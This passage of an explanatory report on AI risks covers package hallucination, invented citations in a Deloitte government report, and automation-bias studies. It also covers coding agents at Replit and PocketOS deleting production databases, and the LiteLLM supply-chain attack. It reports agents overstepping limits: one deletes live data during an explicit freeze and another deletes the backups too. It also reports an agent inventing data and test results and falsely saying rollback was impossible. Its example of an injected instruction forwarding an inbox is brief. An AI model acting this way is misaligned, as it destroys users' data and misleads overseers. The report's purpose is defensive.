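Fine-tuning reduced hallucinations the most but made the code worse, with DeepSeek Coder's score on a standard programming test falling from 51.4% to 25.3%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, grounding cut the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, though the two figures are based on different numbers of package names. Grounding makes an assistant more useful because developers reject fewer suggestions, but it cannot replace the approved list, since even a 2% error rate lets some bad names through.

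### Checking other kinds of claim

The same arrangement works wherever a program can compare a model's claim with a reliable record before anyone acts on it.

| Claim | Cheap check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Last night's backup succeeded" | Read the backup program's own status | A backup file that nobody can restore |
| "The court decided this in Smith v Jones" | Look the case up in a court database | A real case that does not support the argument |
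| "Your balance is €412" | Have code read the ledger and insert the number | A ledger entry that is itself wrong |

The balance is the easiest because the model does not have to produce the number. It can write the sentence and leave a gap for the application to fill. The travel-expenses assistant could state the hotel limit the same way, with code copying the figure from the current policy.

The legal citation has the same weakness as tabula. A program can confirm within seconds that a case exists, but a lawyer may need an hour to read the judgment and learn whether it supports the point. Grounding shortens the work if the assistant quotes the passage it relies on, because a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the judgment and the lawyer can start reading there.

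Some claims can't be checked easily. An assistant might explain why sales fell, predict that a supplier will deliver late or recommend one treatment over another, and no record contains the answer. A team can limit the consequences of acting on such a claim, for example by allowing only reversible actions, or have a qualified person actually review it. Claims that something is absent take particularly long to check. If the assistant reports that a 90-page contract contains no penalty for early termination, it has no passage to quote, and whoever wants to be sure has to read the contract.

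## Over-reliance in a Deloitte report for the Australian government

An invented citation causes harm only when someone accepts it. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited books and articles nobody had written and quoted a judge from paragraphs that do not exist. Both Deloitte's staff and the client had looked over the text before publication.

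The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software for checking that people on income support meet their obligations. According to the department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte examined the system against policy, business rules and IT. Newsday (2025) reports that the review cost A$440,000, about US$290,000. Deloitte found that the department could not produce any record of people making decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement.

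### The false references

*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem. He read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The Australian Financial Review took the matter to Deloitte and the department on 22 August 2025.

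The table draws on e-mails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. *Amato*, a court case about automated welfare debts, ended in 2019.

| What the report cited | What turned out to be there |
|---|---|
| A book by Crawford on welfare and the rule of law, in six footnotes | No such book |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams | No such article |
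| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | An article in the same journal issue with a different title |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders in *Amato* | No such quotation and no such paragraphs |
| A 2021 case number for *Amato* | An unrelated migration case |

Deloitte first told the department that the errors were only in footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the *Amato* quotation, which was in the body of the report.

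### How the errors got past the reviewers

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. After finishing the analysis, the team had used AI tools to shorten an existing summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team pasted in its source list and draft citations. A model asked to complete a citation can make up a plausible title to fill a gap, much as it can invent a package name.

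The work probably looked too clerical to need close review. Everyone on the team had training that stressed checking all output against the sources, and Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the output. They corrected some errors but missed others.

The department also had a chance to catch them. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the footnotes and layout, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The citation to the invented book had no link, so the official didn't catch it. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter document delivered in June, had already cited the same book.

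After the newspaper's enquiry, which named four works, the department looked up the references one by one. In the final report alone, the checkers could not find the source for about twenty entries, some of which repeated the same work. A few may be genuine documents that are no longer online, but the systematic check clearly found far more than one expert had from memory.

Even this check was imperfect. One footnote places Rik van Berkel's study of Dutch social assistance in a yearbook and another in a journal, but the checkers marked both as accurate. They had found a work with the right title and apparently did not compare the other details.

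In an October letter of apology, Deloitte's chief executive admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the September letter, which described a review carried out in line with company policy. The remedy depends on which account is correct. The process needs changing if staff followed it and still missed the errors, but it needs enforcing if they skipped it. A record of who opened each source would have shown which happened.

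### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

The department had agreed to one use of AI, a tool for analysing the system's code. In a second set of released letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary complains that Deloitte never told the department that AI had caused the citation errors. Deloitte had assured the Department of Finance that it had told the department this.

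The revised report came out on 3 October with a disclosure about AI in its methodology. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the Australian Financial Review's article, quotes the disclosure, which names a GPT-4o tool that the department licensed and hosted, the one agreed on for code. Deloitte's list of changes mentions no disclosure of the tools that had garbled the citations, and the update note in Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) mentions citation errors but not AI. Someone who read only the revised report could easily blame the GPT-4o tool for citation errors that other tools had caused.

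Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release on a Senate hearing. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a similar allegation about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada. The Australian department published another corrected version of its report in February 2026.

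Deloitte maintains that none of the corrections affects its findings. That is plausible for findings based on code, interviews and internal documents, but harder to accept where the report relies on research literature. Deloitte replaced the missing Adams article on social security with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. Because the two articles cover such different subjects, the report's argument probably never depended on the original citation.

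### Experiments on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Most of the good experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with a known answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

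| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. No real AI product was involved, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they attribute to a machine, rather than how often a working product misleads people.

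*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with it. Citations had a mixed effect. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted 77% of the correct answers they had missed on their own, compared with 34% otherwise. But when the model was wrong and they had been right, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% to 35%.

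Part of that drop may come from the method, because the physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer. Someone already inclined to believe an answer may be quicker to see support for it. Still, a reference can make a wrong answer more convincing, even to a reader who has looked at the reference.

Showing the model's reasoning, a popular remedy meant to help people spot bad arguments, has had mostly discouraging results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found the same when physicians could read a language model's reasoning, though its estimates are very imprecise. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026),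 physicians trusted 27.4% of the wrong outputs from a reasoning model and 23.9% of those from an agent. The difference was larger for correct outputs, of which they rejected 52.9% from the reasoning model and 4.6% from the agent.

A warning label gives the reader even less information than an explanation does. It can remind people that errors happen, but it does not show which footnote is wrong.

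These results do not apply directly to a consultant's report, because a diagnosis takes judgement, while anyone with library access can check in minutes whether a book exists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. This is another reason to have the assistant quote the passage it relies on.

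### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing cases that an AI tool made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions on such material. The database is good evidence that trained professionals with a duty to the court submit text they have not checked.

Like the incident records behind the OWASP ranking, the total is not an error rate, because it omits both false citations that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers checked properly. It can also rise because more lawyers use AI or because judges have started looking for false citations, even if each lawyer is as careful as before. A firm filling in the likelihood column would learn more from checking fifty of its own recent filings.

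### Controls on what people accept

The times are estimates for a team that produces documents with an AI assistant.

| Control | Time | What it catches | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person opens every cited source | Same day | Missing works and false quotations | Misread sources; signing without looking |
| Check a random sample | Same day | Widespread errors | Isolated errors |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Days within a team; the next contract for a supplier | Nothing directly, but reviewers know where to look | Undisclosed use |
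| Train staff | Weeks | Ignorance of how models fail | Haste and habit |
| Ask for the person's own answer first | Weeks, if the interface must change | Some automatic agreement | People who abandon a right answer |

The fastest mitigation is the source rule, which requires a reviewer to find each cited passage, confirm that it supports the sentence, and sign for that reference. Confirming that a work exists is not enough. In its enquiry, the newspaper objected that Carney's article, which does exist, argued against the kind of system Deloitte cited it to support. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic", and a reviewer would need to read the article to judge whether it was.

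Following the rule doesn't take much time. The final report had 141 numbered footnotes, and checking them all at five minutes each would take about twelve hours, on a contract that ran for six months. The time becomes a serious burden for a team that produces such documents every day, which may have to check only a sample.

If 20 of the 141 footnotes are bad, a random sample of ten has about an 80% chance of including at least one, and finding one should trigger a full check. If only two are bad, the chance falls to about 14%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect careless production, but it is unlikely to catch a single invented quotation. Every quotation should be checked regardless of what the sample shows, because a program can do most of the checking.

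Disclosure before delivery would have helped the department. An official who knew that a model had completed the citations might have looked up the books as well as clicking on the links. Deloitte already had an internal policy on telling clients about AI use, and according to the deputy secretary's letter, Deloitte acknowledged that staff had not followed it. A contract can strengthen such a policy by making payment depend on a signed list of checked sources.

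The case also shows the limits of training, since the whole team had received it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI assistance when they are taught how it works. That benefit is to their overall performance, which can improve even if they still accept some wrong advice. A team should treat training as support for the source rule.

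Asking people for their own answer first is meant to give them something to defend. The evidence is mixed. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, and reports no advantage for either order. The method works for a diagnosis or a credit decision, but not for details such as an article's page number, on which people have no prior opinion.

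Human reviewers are likely to check less carefully as approvals become frequent. A reviewer who opens a hundred sound references in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and the radiologists had seen only ten good suggestions before the errors began. The team can rotate reviewers, limit how many references one person checks in a session, and leave routine comparisons to software.

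The team can also test directly how attentive its reviewers are. Before a review, a colleague adds five made-up references to a copy of the draft and keeps a list of them. If the reviewer finds only two, the team knows that a signed checklist is weaker evidence of a careful review than it appears, and it can repeat the test after changing the procedure.

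## Excessive agency when a coding agent deleted a production database

Deloitte's reviewers could read the text before it did any harm, but an agent with tools can act on a mistake before anyone sees it. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a website where people build software by describing what they want, deleted the live records of an application that a customer was building. This was an example of excessive agency, which rose to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

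### What happened in July 2025

The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. He was trying "vibe coding", or building software through conversation with a model, and posted about it daily on X. The application was a front end for a database of business contacts.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts in order. He was enthusiastic at first and ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, but then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test results. He also told it to stop changing things, an instruction that Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*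 reproduces a post of 18 July in which he wrote that the agent had deleted the production database the day before.

When he asked the agent whether it had done this without permission during a freeze, it answered yes. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The same day, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds of his complaint about the first.

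Replit introduced its safeguards over about seven weeks. It launched separate development and production databases on 21 July, as a beta for new applications, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). A company post of 29 July describes checkpoints, rollback and better access to documentation for the agent. Replit's (2025) changelog of 5 September includes Plan mode, for discussing work without carrying it out.

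Some parts of the story are better supported than others.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Lemkin and Masad |
| A freeze was in force | Lemkin; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes in general |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | The agent's message, which Lemkin repeated |
| The agent "panicked" when queries returned nothing | The agent only |
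| The agent said that recovery was impossible | Lemkin, with screenshots |
| The data came back | Lemkin and press reports, which differ on who restored it |

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" deserves the least weight. When asked why it did something, a model generates a plausible answer, much as it generates any other text, and people often say they panicked when they explain their mistakes. A log of the commands the agent ran would be far better evidence.

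It is also uncertain whether the agent attempted a cover-up. Lemkin had complained about invented data before the deletion, although SFist (2025) connects that data with an attempt to hide it. A simpler explanation for the false statement about rollback may be that the agent had no information on the feature and made up an answer. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that, according to Masad, the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation.

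The Stack is sceptical, noting that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts, that "production" overstates the status of a project a few days old, and that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback. These are fair criticisms of Lemkin's account, but Masad himself confirmed the central fault, that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

### Three causes and the change that removes each

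OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Functionality is what a tool can do. Permissions are what the tool's account may do in another system. Autonomy is how much the agent can do without a person's confirmation.

Replit's agent had a tool that could send destructive commands to the database. A narrower tool that could read records and add columns but not delete anything would have prevented the loss. It would also have made the agent less useful, since developers regularly delete test records and old columns.

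The agent's permissions were too broad because the test and live versions of the application shared one database, as Lemkin's company explains (SaaStr). Lemkin had assumed the databases were separate. If the live data had been in a second database that the agent had no login to change, the same command would have erased only test data. This was the best single change available because the agent could still have changed the test database freely.

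The agent had too much autonomy because it could run a destructive command without anyone confirming it, and it did. Requiring Lemkin to click a button before the command ran would have let him refuse. But he was building without a developer, so he might not have understood what he was approving.

Any one of the three changes could therefore have prevented the deletion. They also protect against attacks. In OWASP's example, an injected instruction makes an assistant that summarises e-mail forward the inbox to a stranger. A tool without a send function, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" would prevent this.

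### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin's freeze was only a sentence in the prompt, so it could make a deletion less likely but could not rule it out. If a model obeys such an instruction for 99.9% of its commands, and each command is independent, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 commands is about 63%.

Repeating a warning doesn't change this. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but The Register mentions them alongside a different error, a database of 4,000 fictional people, so some may not have concerned the freeze.

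An access control works outside the model. In PostgreSQL, the database software that Replit uses, an administrator can create a login that may read tables and do nothing else to them:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
```

`SELECT` grants permission to read. If the agent connects as `agent_reader` and tries to delete the executives' records, PostgreSQL rejects the command, whatever led the model to issue it. This protection works only if the agent has no other login. An agent that can also find the table owner's password can delete everything.

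The same distinction applies to Replit's planning feature. SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze. The feature would do so if the platform removed every tool that writes to the project until the user switched the mode off. Replit's *Plan Mode* describes planning without changes to the application's code or data. Another Replit documentation page says that no separate mode is necessary and advises users to say explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. Users who follow that advice rely on an instruction in a prompt, as Lemkin did.

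### A deletion that included the backups

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, did this with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the request also deleted the backups.

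The permissions were again too broad. The agent used an access token that was made for managing web domains but could also delete storage volumes, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a blog that quotes Crane. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

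Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Before the recovery, PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway admitting that deletions through its programming interface had until then run immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours. This inconveniences customers little, though anyone who wants to erase personal data permanently has to wait two days longer.

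PocketOS's case is worse than Lemkin's because one token gave access to both the data and the means of recovering it. These two incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents delete databases, because both became known through a founder's public complaint.

### Controls in order of speed

The times are estimates for a small team that manages its own database.

| Control | Time | Cost in usefulness | What remains |
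|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's write and delete rights on live data | Minutes to hours | A person has to apply repairs to live data | Damage to test data; leaks of what the agent reads |
| Copy backups to an account the agent cannot reach | Hours | None for the agent; the team pays for storage | Records added since the last copy; the outage |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Hours if the tool has a setting, otherwise days | The agent waits until somebody answers | Careless approvals; commands the rule misses |
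| Separate test from production credentials | Days | Test data is less realistic | Losses when a change goes live |
| Run tools with the user's own rights | Weeks | More logins; overnight jobs need another arrangement | Anything the user is allowed to delete |

Revoking write and delete rights is the fastest mitigation. A tester can check it by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete a dummy record from the live database. The team should also search the agent's working files for other passwords and tokens, because the PocketOS agent did its damage with a token intended for something else. Narrower rights also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token.

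Lemkin could not have revoked these rights because Replit had designed the shared database, and SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible. A customer in that position can export a copy of the data before each session, or keep important records off the platform until the supplier separates development from production.

Separating credentials takes longer because the team needs a second database and a procedure for moving changes across. The table compares the rights Replit's agent had before the incident, as SaaStr describes them, with those in Replit's current documentation.

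| Right | July 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Change test data | Yes | Yes |
| Read live data | Yes, directly | Yes, through a read-only copy |
| Change or delete live records | Yes | No |
| Change the structure of live tables | Yes | Only when the user publishes and approves the change |

The agent still has almost everything it needs to build software. It can investigate faults by reading the copy of the live data, although very recent records may take a moment to appear there.

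Publishing is the main remaining risk. If the agent renames a column in the test database and the user does not confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in that column. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try them on a copy first. The separation also took longer to reach everyone than the July announcement suggests. Under the older system, a copied project kept using the original project's database, even after the copy was published. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

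Running tools with the user's rights suits systems with many users. If the expenses assistant opens the ledger as the employee asking the question, it cannot show her a colleague's claims. This control would not have helped Lemkin, who owned the database and had the right to delete it.

OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent can take in a given period, to reduce damage rather than prevent it. They would have done little for PocketOS, where a single request deleted the production database.

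### Which actions need approval

An agent that keeps stopping for permission saves its user little work. If it issued 300 commands a day and each approval took 20 seconds, the user would spend 100 minutes a day approving commands. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that the user would soon approve them without reading.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for every command, and OWASP asks for it only for high-impact actions. If three of the 300 commands cannot be undone, approving them takes a minute. The hard part is finding those three, and ordinary code has to do it because a model that has misjudged a command may also misjudge whether it is dangerous. A rule that matches the word "delete" is easy to write, but it misses a script that erases a table as one of its steps. The check is more reliable at the database or the cloud provider, because every deletion has to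 go through there.

The request should state the consequence in words the user understands, such as "This will delete 1,206 records from the live database," because a non-programmer cannot judge a line of SQL. Software can get that number by running the deletion inside a transaction, counting the affected rows and then rolling it back. The agent should not write the description, since its statements about the database may be wrong.

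Making an action reversible is often better than requiring approval for it. With Railway's 48-hour delay, an agent can delete a volume without waiting for anyone, and the owner has two days to notice. Approval is then necessary only for irreversible actions, such as sending money or e-mailing customers.

### Getting the data back

After a deletion, the first step is to cut off the agent's access so it cannot do more damage while trying to repair the database. The second is to check the provider's documentation or ask its support staff what can be restored. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claims about the database.

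Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a checkpoint includes the code, the files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. Restoring one discards everything that came later, including good work. In a live application, that may include customers' orders, so it is safer to restore the backup as a separate database and copy the missing records into the live one.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. The simplest arrangement is a nightly copy to a second account whose login is not stored on the developer's machine or the agent's. Once a month, a person should restore that copy to an empty database and compare the record counts themselves rather than rely on the agent's report.

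## Supply-chain compromise of a package used to run LLMs

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with its credentials, but other software on the same machine may be able to copy those credentials. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM connects applications to language models from many companies. It was a real package, unlike those that coding models invent, and was normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

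### A stolen publishing key

The attack started with another product, the security scanner Trivy. Its maker, Aqua Security (2026), disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attacker used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy and point existing version labels at malicious code.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests code and publishes releases. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that the pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy to use, so it could pick up a malicious one. All the steps also shared one environment, so Trivy could read long-lived keys for publishing to PyPI that it did not need. The theft of the keys probably happened between 19 and 24 March, but the exact time is not public.

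The attacker then uploaded the malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's code on GitHub. Anyone who compared the two sites would have found no matching release on GitHub.

### Two and a half hours on PyPI

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, found the malware. Most of the times below come from FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026).

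| 24 March, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The engineer's code editor downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | The laptop freezes and the engineer forces a restart |
| 11:40 | He finds the malware |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI still offers it, and reports it |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |
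| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted both versions |

He noticed it because the attacker made a mistake. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts. That file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, until about 11,000 processes had overwhelmed the laptop. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. The engineer investigated with a coding agent, which at first told him that the processes were not malicious, and the warning would have come later if he had accepted that answer.

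Accounts differ on how long the malware was available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is more credible, because the engineer downloaded a fresh copy at 11:58, after both shorter periods had ended. The difference matters when searching old logs, because the search scripts on LiteLLM's page stop by default at 12:44, about 27 minutes before the quarantine. A team should extend the search to 16:00, the end of the period LiteLLM treats as risky.

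### What the malware took

Both versions searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, keys for cloud services and remote servers, and environment variables, where developers often store secrets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to the attacker. Version 1.82.8 sent the data to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also tried to install a back door that would remain after someone removed the package, and to spread through Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers.

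The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway server, so it did not affect developers who used only the library. According to FutureSearch, installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the malware.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM is normally installed roughly 1,700 times a minute, so nearly half of all installations were taking whatever version was newest. The number of victims is unknown, because an automated build system can download the same package many times a day. Mercor, an AI start-up whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

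Many people installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it directly, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway with its dependencies included, were not affected because LiteLLM had pinned the package versions inside it.

### Why attackers want a model gateway

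A company that uses several AI providers can run LiteLLM as a gateway. Each application sends its requests to the gateway, which checks the application's key, chooses a model and forwards the request with the provider's key. Developers never handle the providers' keys, and the company can track spending in one place. But an attacker who gets into the gateway may obtain the keys for every provider.

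An attack in April shows that at least one attacker understood this. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes attempts to exploit a SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's gateway. The attacker directly targeted the three database tables that hold keys and settings, ignoring those for users and teams. Clark, of the security company Sysdig, saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen key, so the headline of SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* slightly overstates his evidence. The SC Media article adds that a gateway also handles prompts and responses, which may be worth more than the keys if employees discuss confidential work.

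Developers' machines and build systems also often contain keys for publishing other packages, which the attacker can use to spread malware further. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs attributes both attacks to the same campaign.

LiteLLM has remained popular. pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026), in a page from November, shows about 97 million downloads in 30 days, including downloads by automated systems.

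### Model files and tool servers

Attackers can also get in through a model file. A model consists mostly of numbers, but many developers save models in Python's pickle format, which can store almost any object. To rebuild the object, Python follows instructions in the file, and those instructions can run a command. This is the unsafe deserialization that also appeared in the GitHub advisories.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded them. The models used an unusual compression format and had an error partway through their pickle data. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. Python follows pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the error. ReversingLabs thought the files were probably a test of the method, so they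 are evidence that it works but weaker evidence that it is common.

The safetensors format removes this risk because it stores the model's weights and their labels without any executable code. A team can require it for new models within hours, though some older models may need converting. Converting a pickle file involves loading it, so that should happen in a sandbox. Safetensors doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights or a separate Python program that comes with the model.

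Tool servers are programs that let a model use a service such as e-mail. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. Skills are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that do a similar job. Both can run with access to an employee's accounts.

In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that lets an assistant send email, had started sending a hidden copy of every message to the package's author. Fifteen earlier versions had worked normally, so a review of the package before adopting it would have found nothing wrong. A team that had locked one of those versions would have been safe until it updated, and could have spotted the added recipient by comparing the two versions before updating.

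A tool server's author can also introduce malware by accident. At FutureSearch, the malicious LiteLLM arrived through one of the company's own old MCP servers, which the code editor started automatically. The engineer's main project required a version of LiteLLM below 1.77.3 and was unaffected. Legitimate tool software can also have flaws. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) published a notice about command injection through Anthropic's MCP development kit.

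### Controls during and before an incident

A team can still prevent damage before it hears of a malicious release, but afterwards it has to contain it. The times here assume a small team.

| When | Control | Time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| During | Pin the last good version | Minutes | Copies already installed; stolen keys |
| During | Search for installations | Hours with an inventory, days without | Machines missing from the inventory |
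| During | Rotate exposed keys | Hours to days | Data already taken; forgotten keys |
| Before | Wait three days before taking new releases | Minutes per machine | Malware that stays hidden longer |
| Before | Accept only model files that cannot run code | Hours | Backdoors in the numbers; accompanying programs |
| Before | Lock versions by hash | Hours to a day per application | A bad version that the team itself locks; late security fixes |
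| Before | Keep an inventory | Days, then regular upkeep | It prevents nothing by itself |

**Pinning** means telling the installer to use one exact version, in this case LiteLLM 1.82.6. It stops new infections within minutes but doesn't help a machine that already has the malware.

The search has to cover laptops, build logs, Docker images and installers' download caches. FutureSearch's old tool server shows that checking project files alone is not enough. FutureSearch's engineer also triggered the malicious package a second time by reopening his editor. Datadog Security Labs also advises looking for back doors and unusual network traffic, because the damage may continue after the package is gone.

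Rotating a key means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. This is the most urgent step for anyone who ran the malware, since removing the package does not revoke stolen keys. The team should rotate keys from a clean machine, or the malware may collect the new ones too. Teams may postpone rotating some keys because it can interrupt services that still use them, but attackers can keep using any stolen key that remains active. Aqua Security's rotation missed some keys, which led to the second attack on Trivy and, from there, to the compromise of LiteLLM.

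During the incident, LiteLLM's public discussion page was a poor source of advice. FutureSearch reports that hundreds of bots flooded it and that someone using the owner's account closed it. Teams can check PyPI's advisories instead.

**Locking by hash** goes further than pinning. A hash, or checksum, is a short code computed from the contents of a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. A secure lock file records a hash beside each package's version. The entry for the last good LiteLLM begins like this:

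```
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e...
```

The installer refuses a file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` records only versions, so its output is not a proper lock file. A lock protects only the team's own builds. If the team publishes a library that accepts any version of LiteLLM, people who install that library can still get the newest LiteLLM version.

An inventory lists the packages, models and tool servers in use, where each one runs and who is responsible for it. Lock files provide much of the package list, but someone has to add the tools employees install themselves.

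Publishers can also reduce the risk. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which LiteLLM has since adopted, replaces long-lived keys with short-lived ones tied to a particular build process. FutureSearch writes that it would have prevented the attack. It probably would have stopped an attack that used a key stolen days earlier, but malware running inside the publishing process could still misuse a short-lived key. Dholakia and Jaff are therefore also moving security scans and publishing into separate environments.

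### Would a waiting period have worked?

The wait that some teams impose on new packages can also cover new versions of packages they already use. In uv, a Python installer, it takes two lines:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

`P3D` means three days. To test the setting, a user can try to install a harmless package released that morning and check that uv refuses it. PyPI recommends applying the setting to the whole machine, which should also cover tool servers that an editor starts through uv.

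A three-day wait would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined in under three hours, and the telnyx releases, which were quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes. It would have helped less against the altered Trivy labels, because they belonged to old releases and a rule based on the release date would have let them through. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that those labels were dangerous for about 12 hours in one component. The remedy for altered labels is to refer to code by its hash, which nobody can redirect.

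Waiting to upgrade delays security fixes. The flaw Clark describes affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update*. That range includes 1.82.6, the version LiteLLM had told people to pin in March. The earlier version 1.83.0 had also fixed other flaws, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's April *Security Update* (2026). Pinning is a good emergency measure, but the team needs to set a date for reviewing it.

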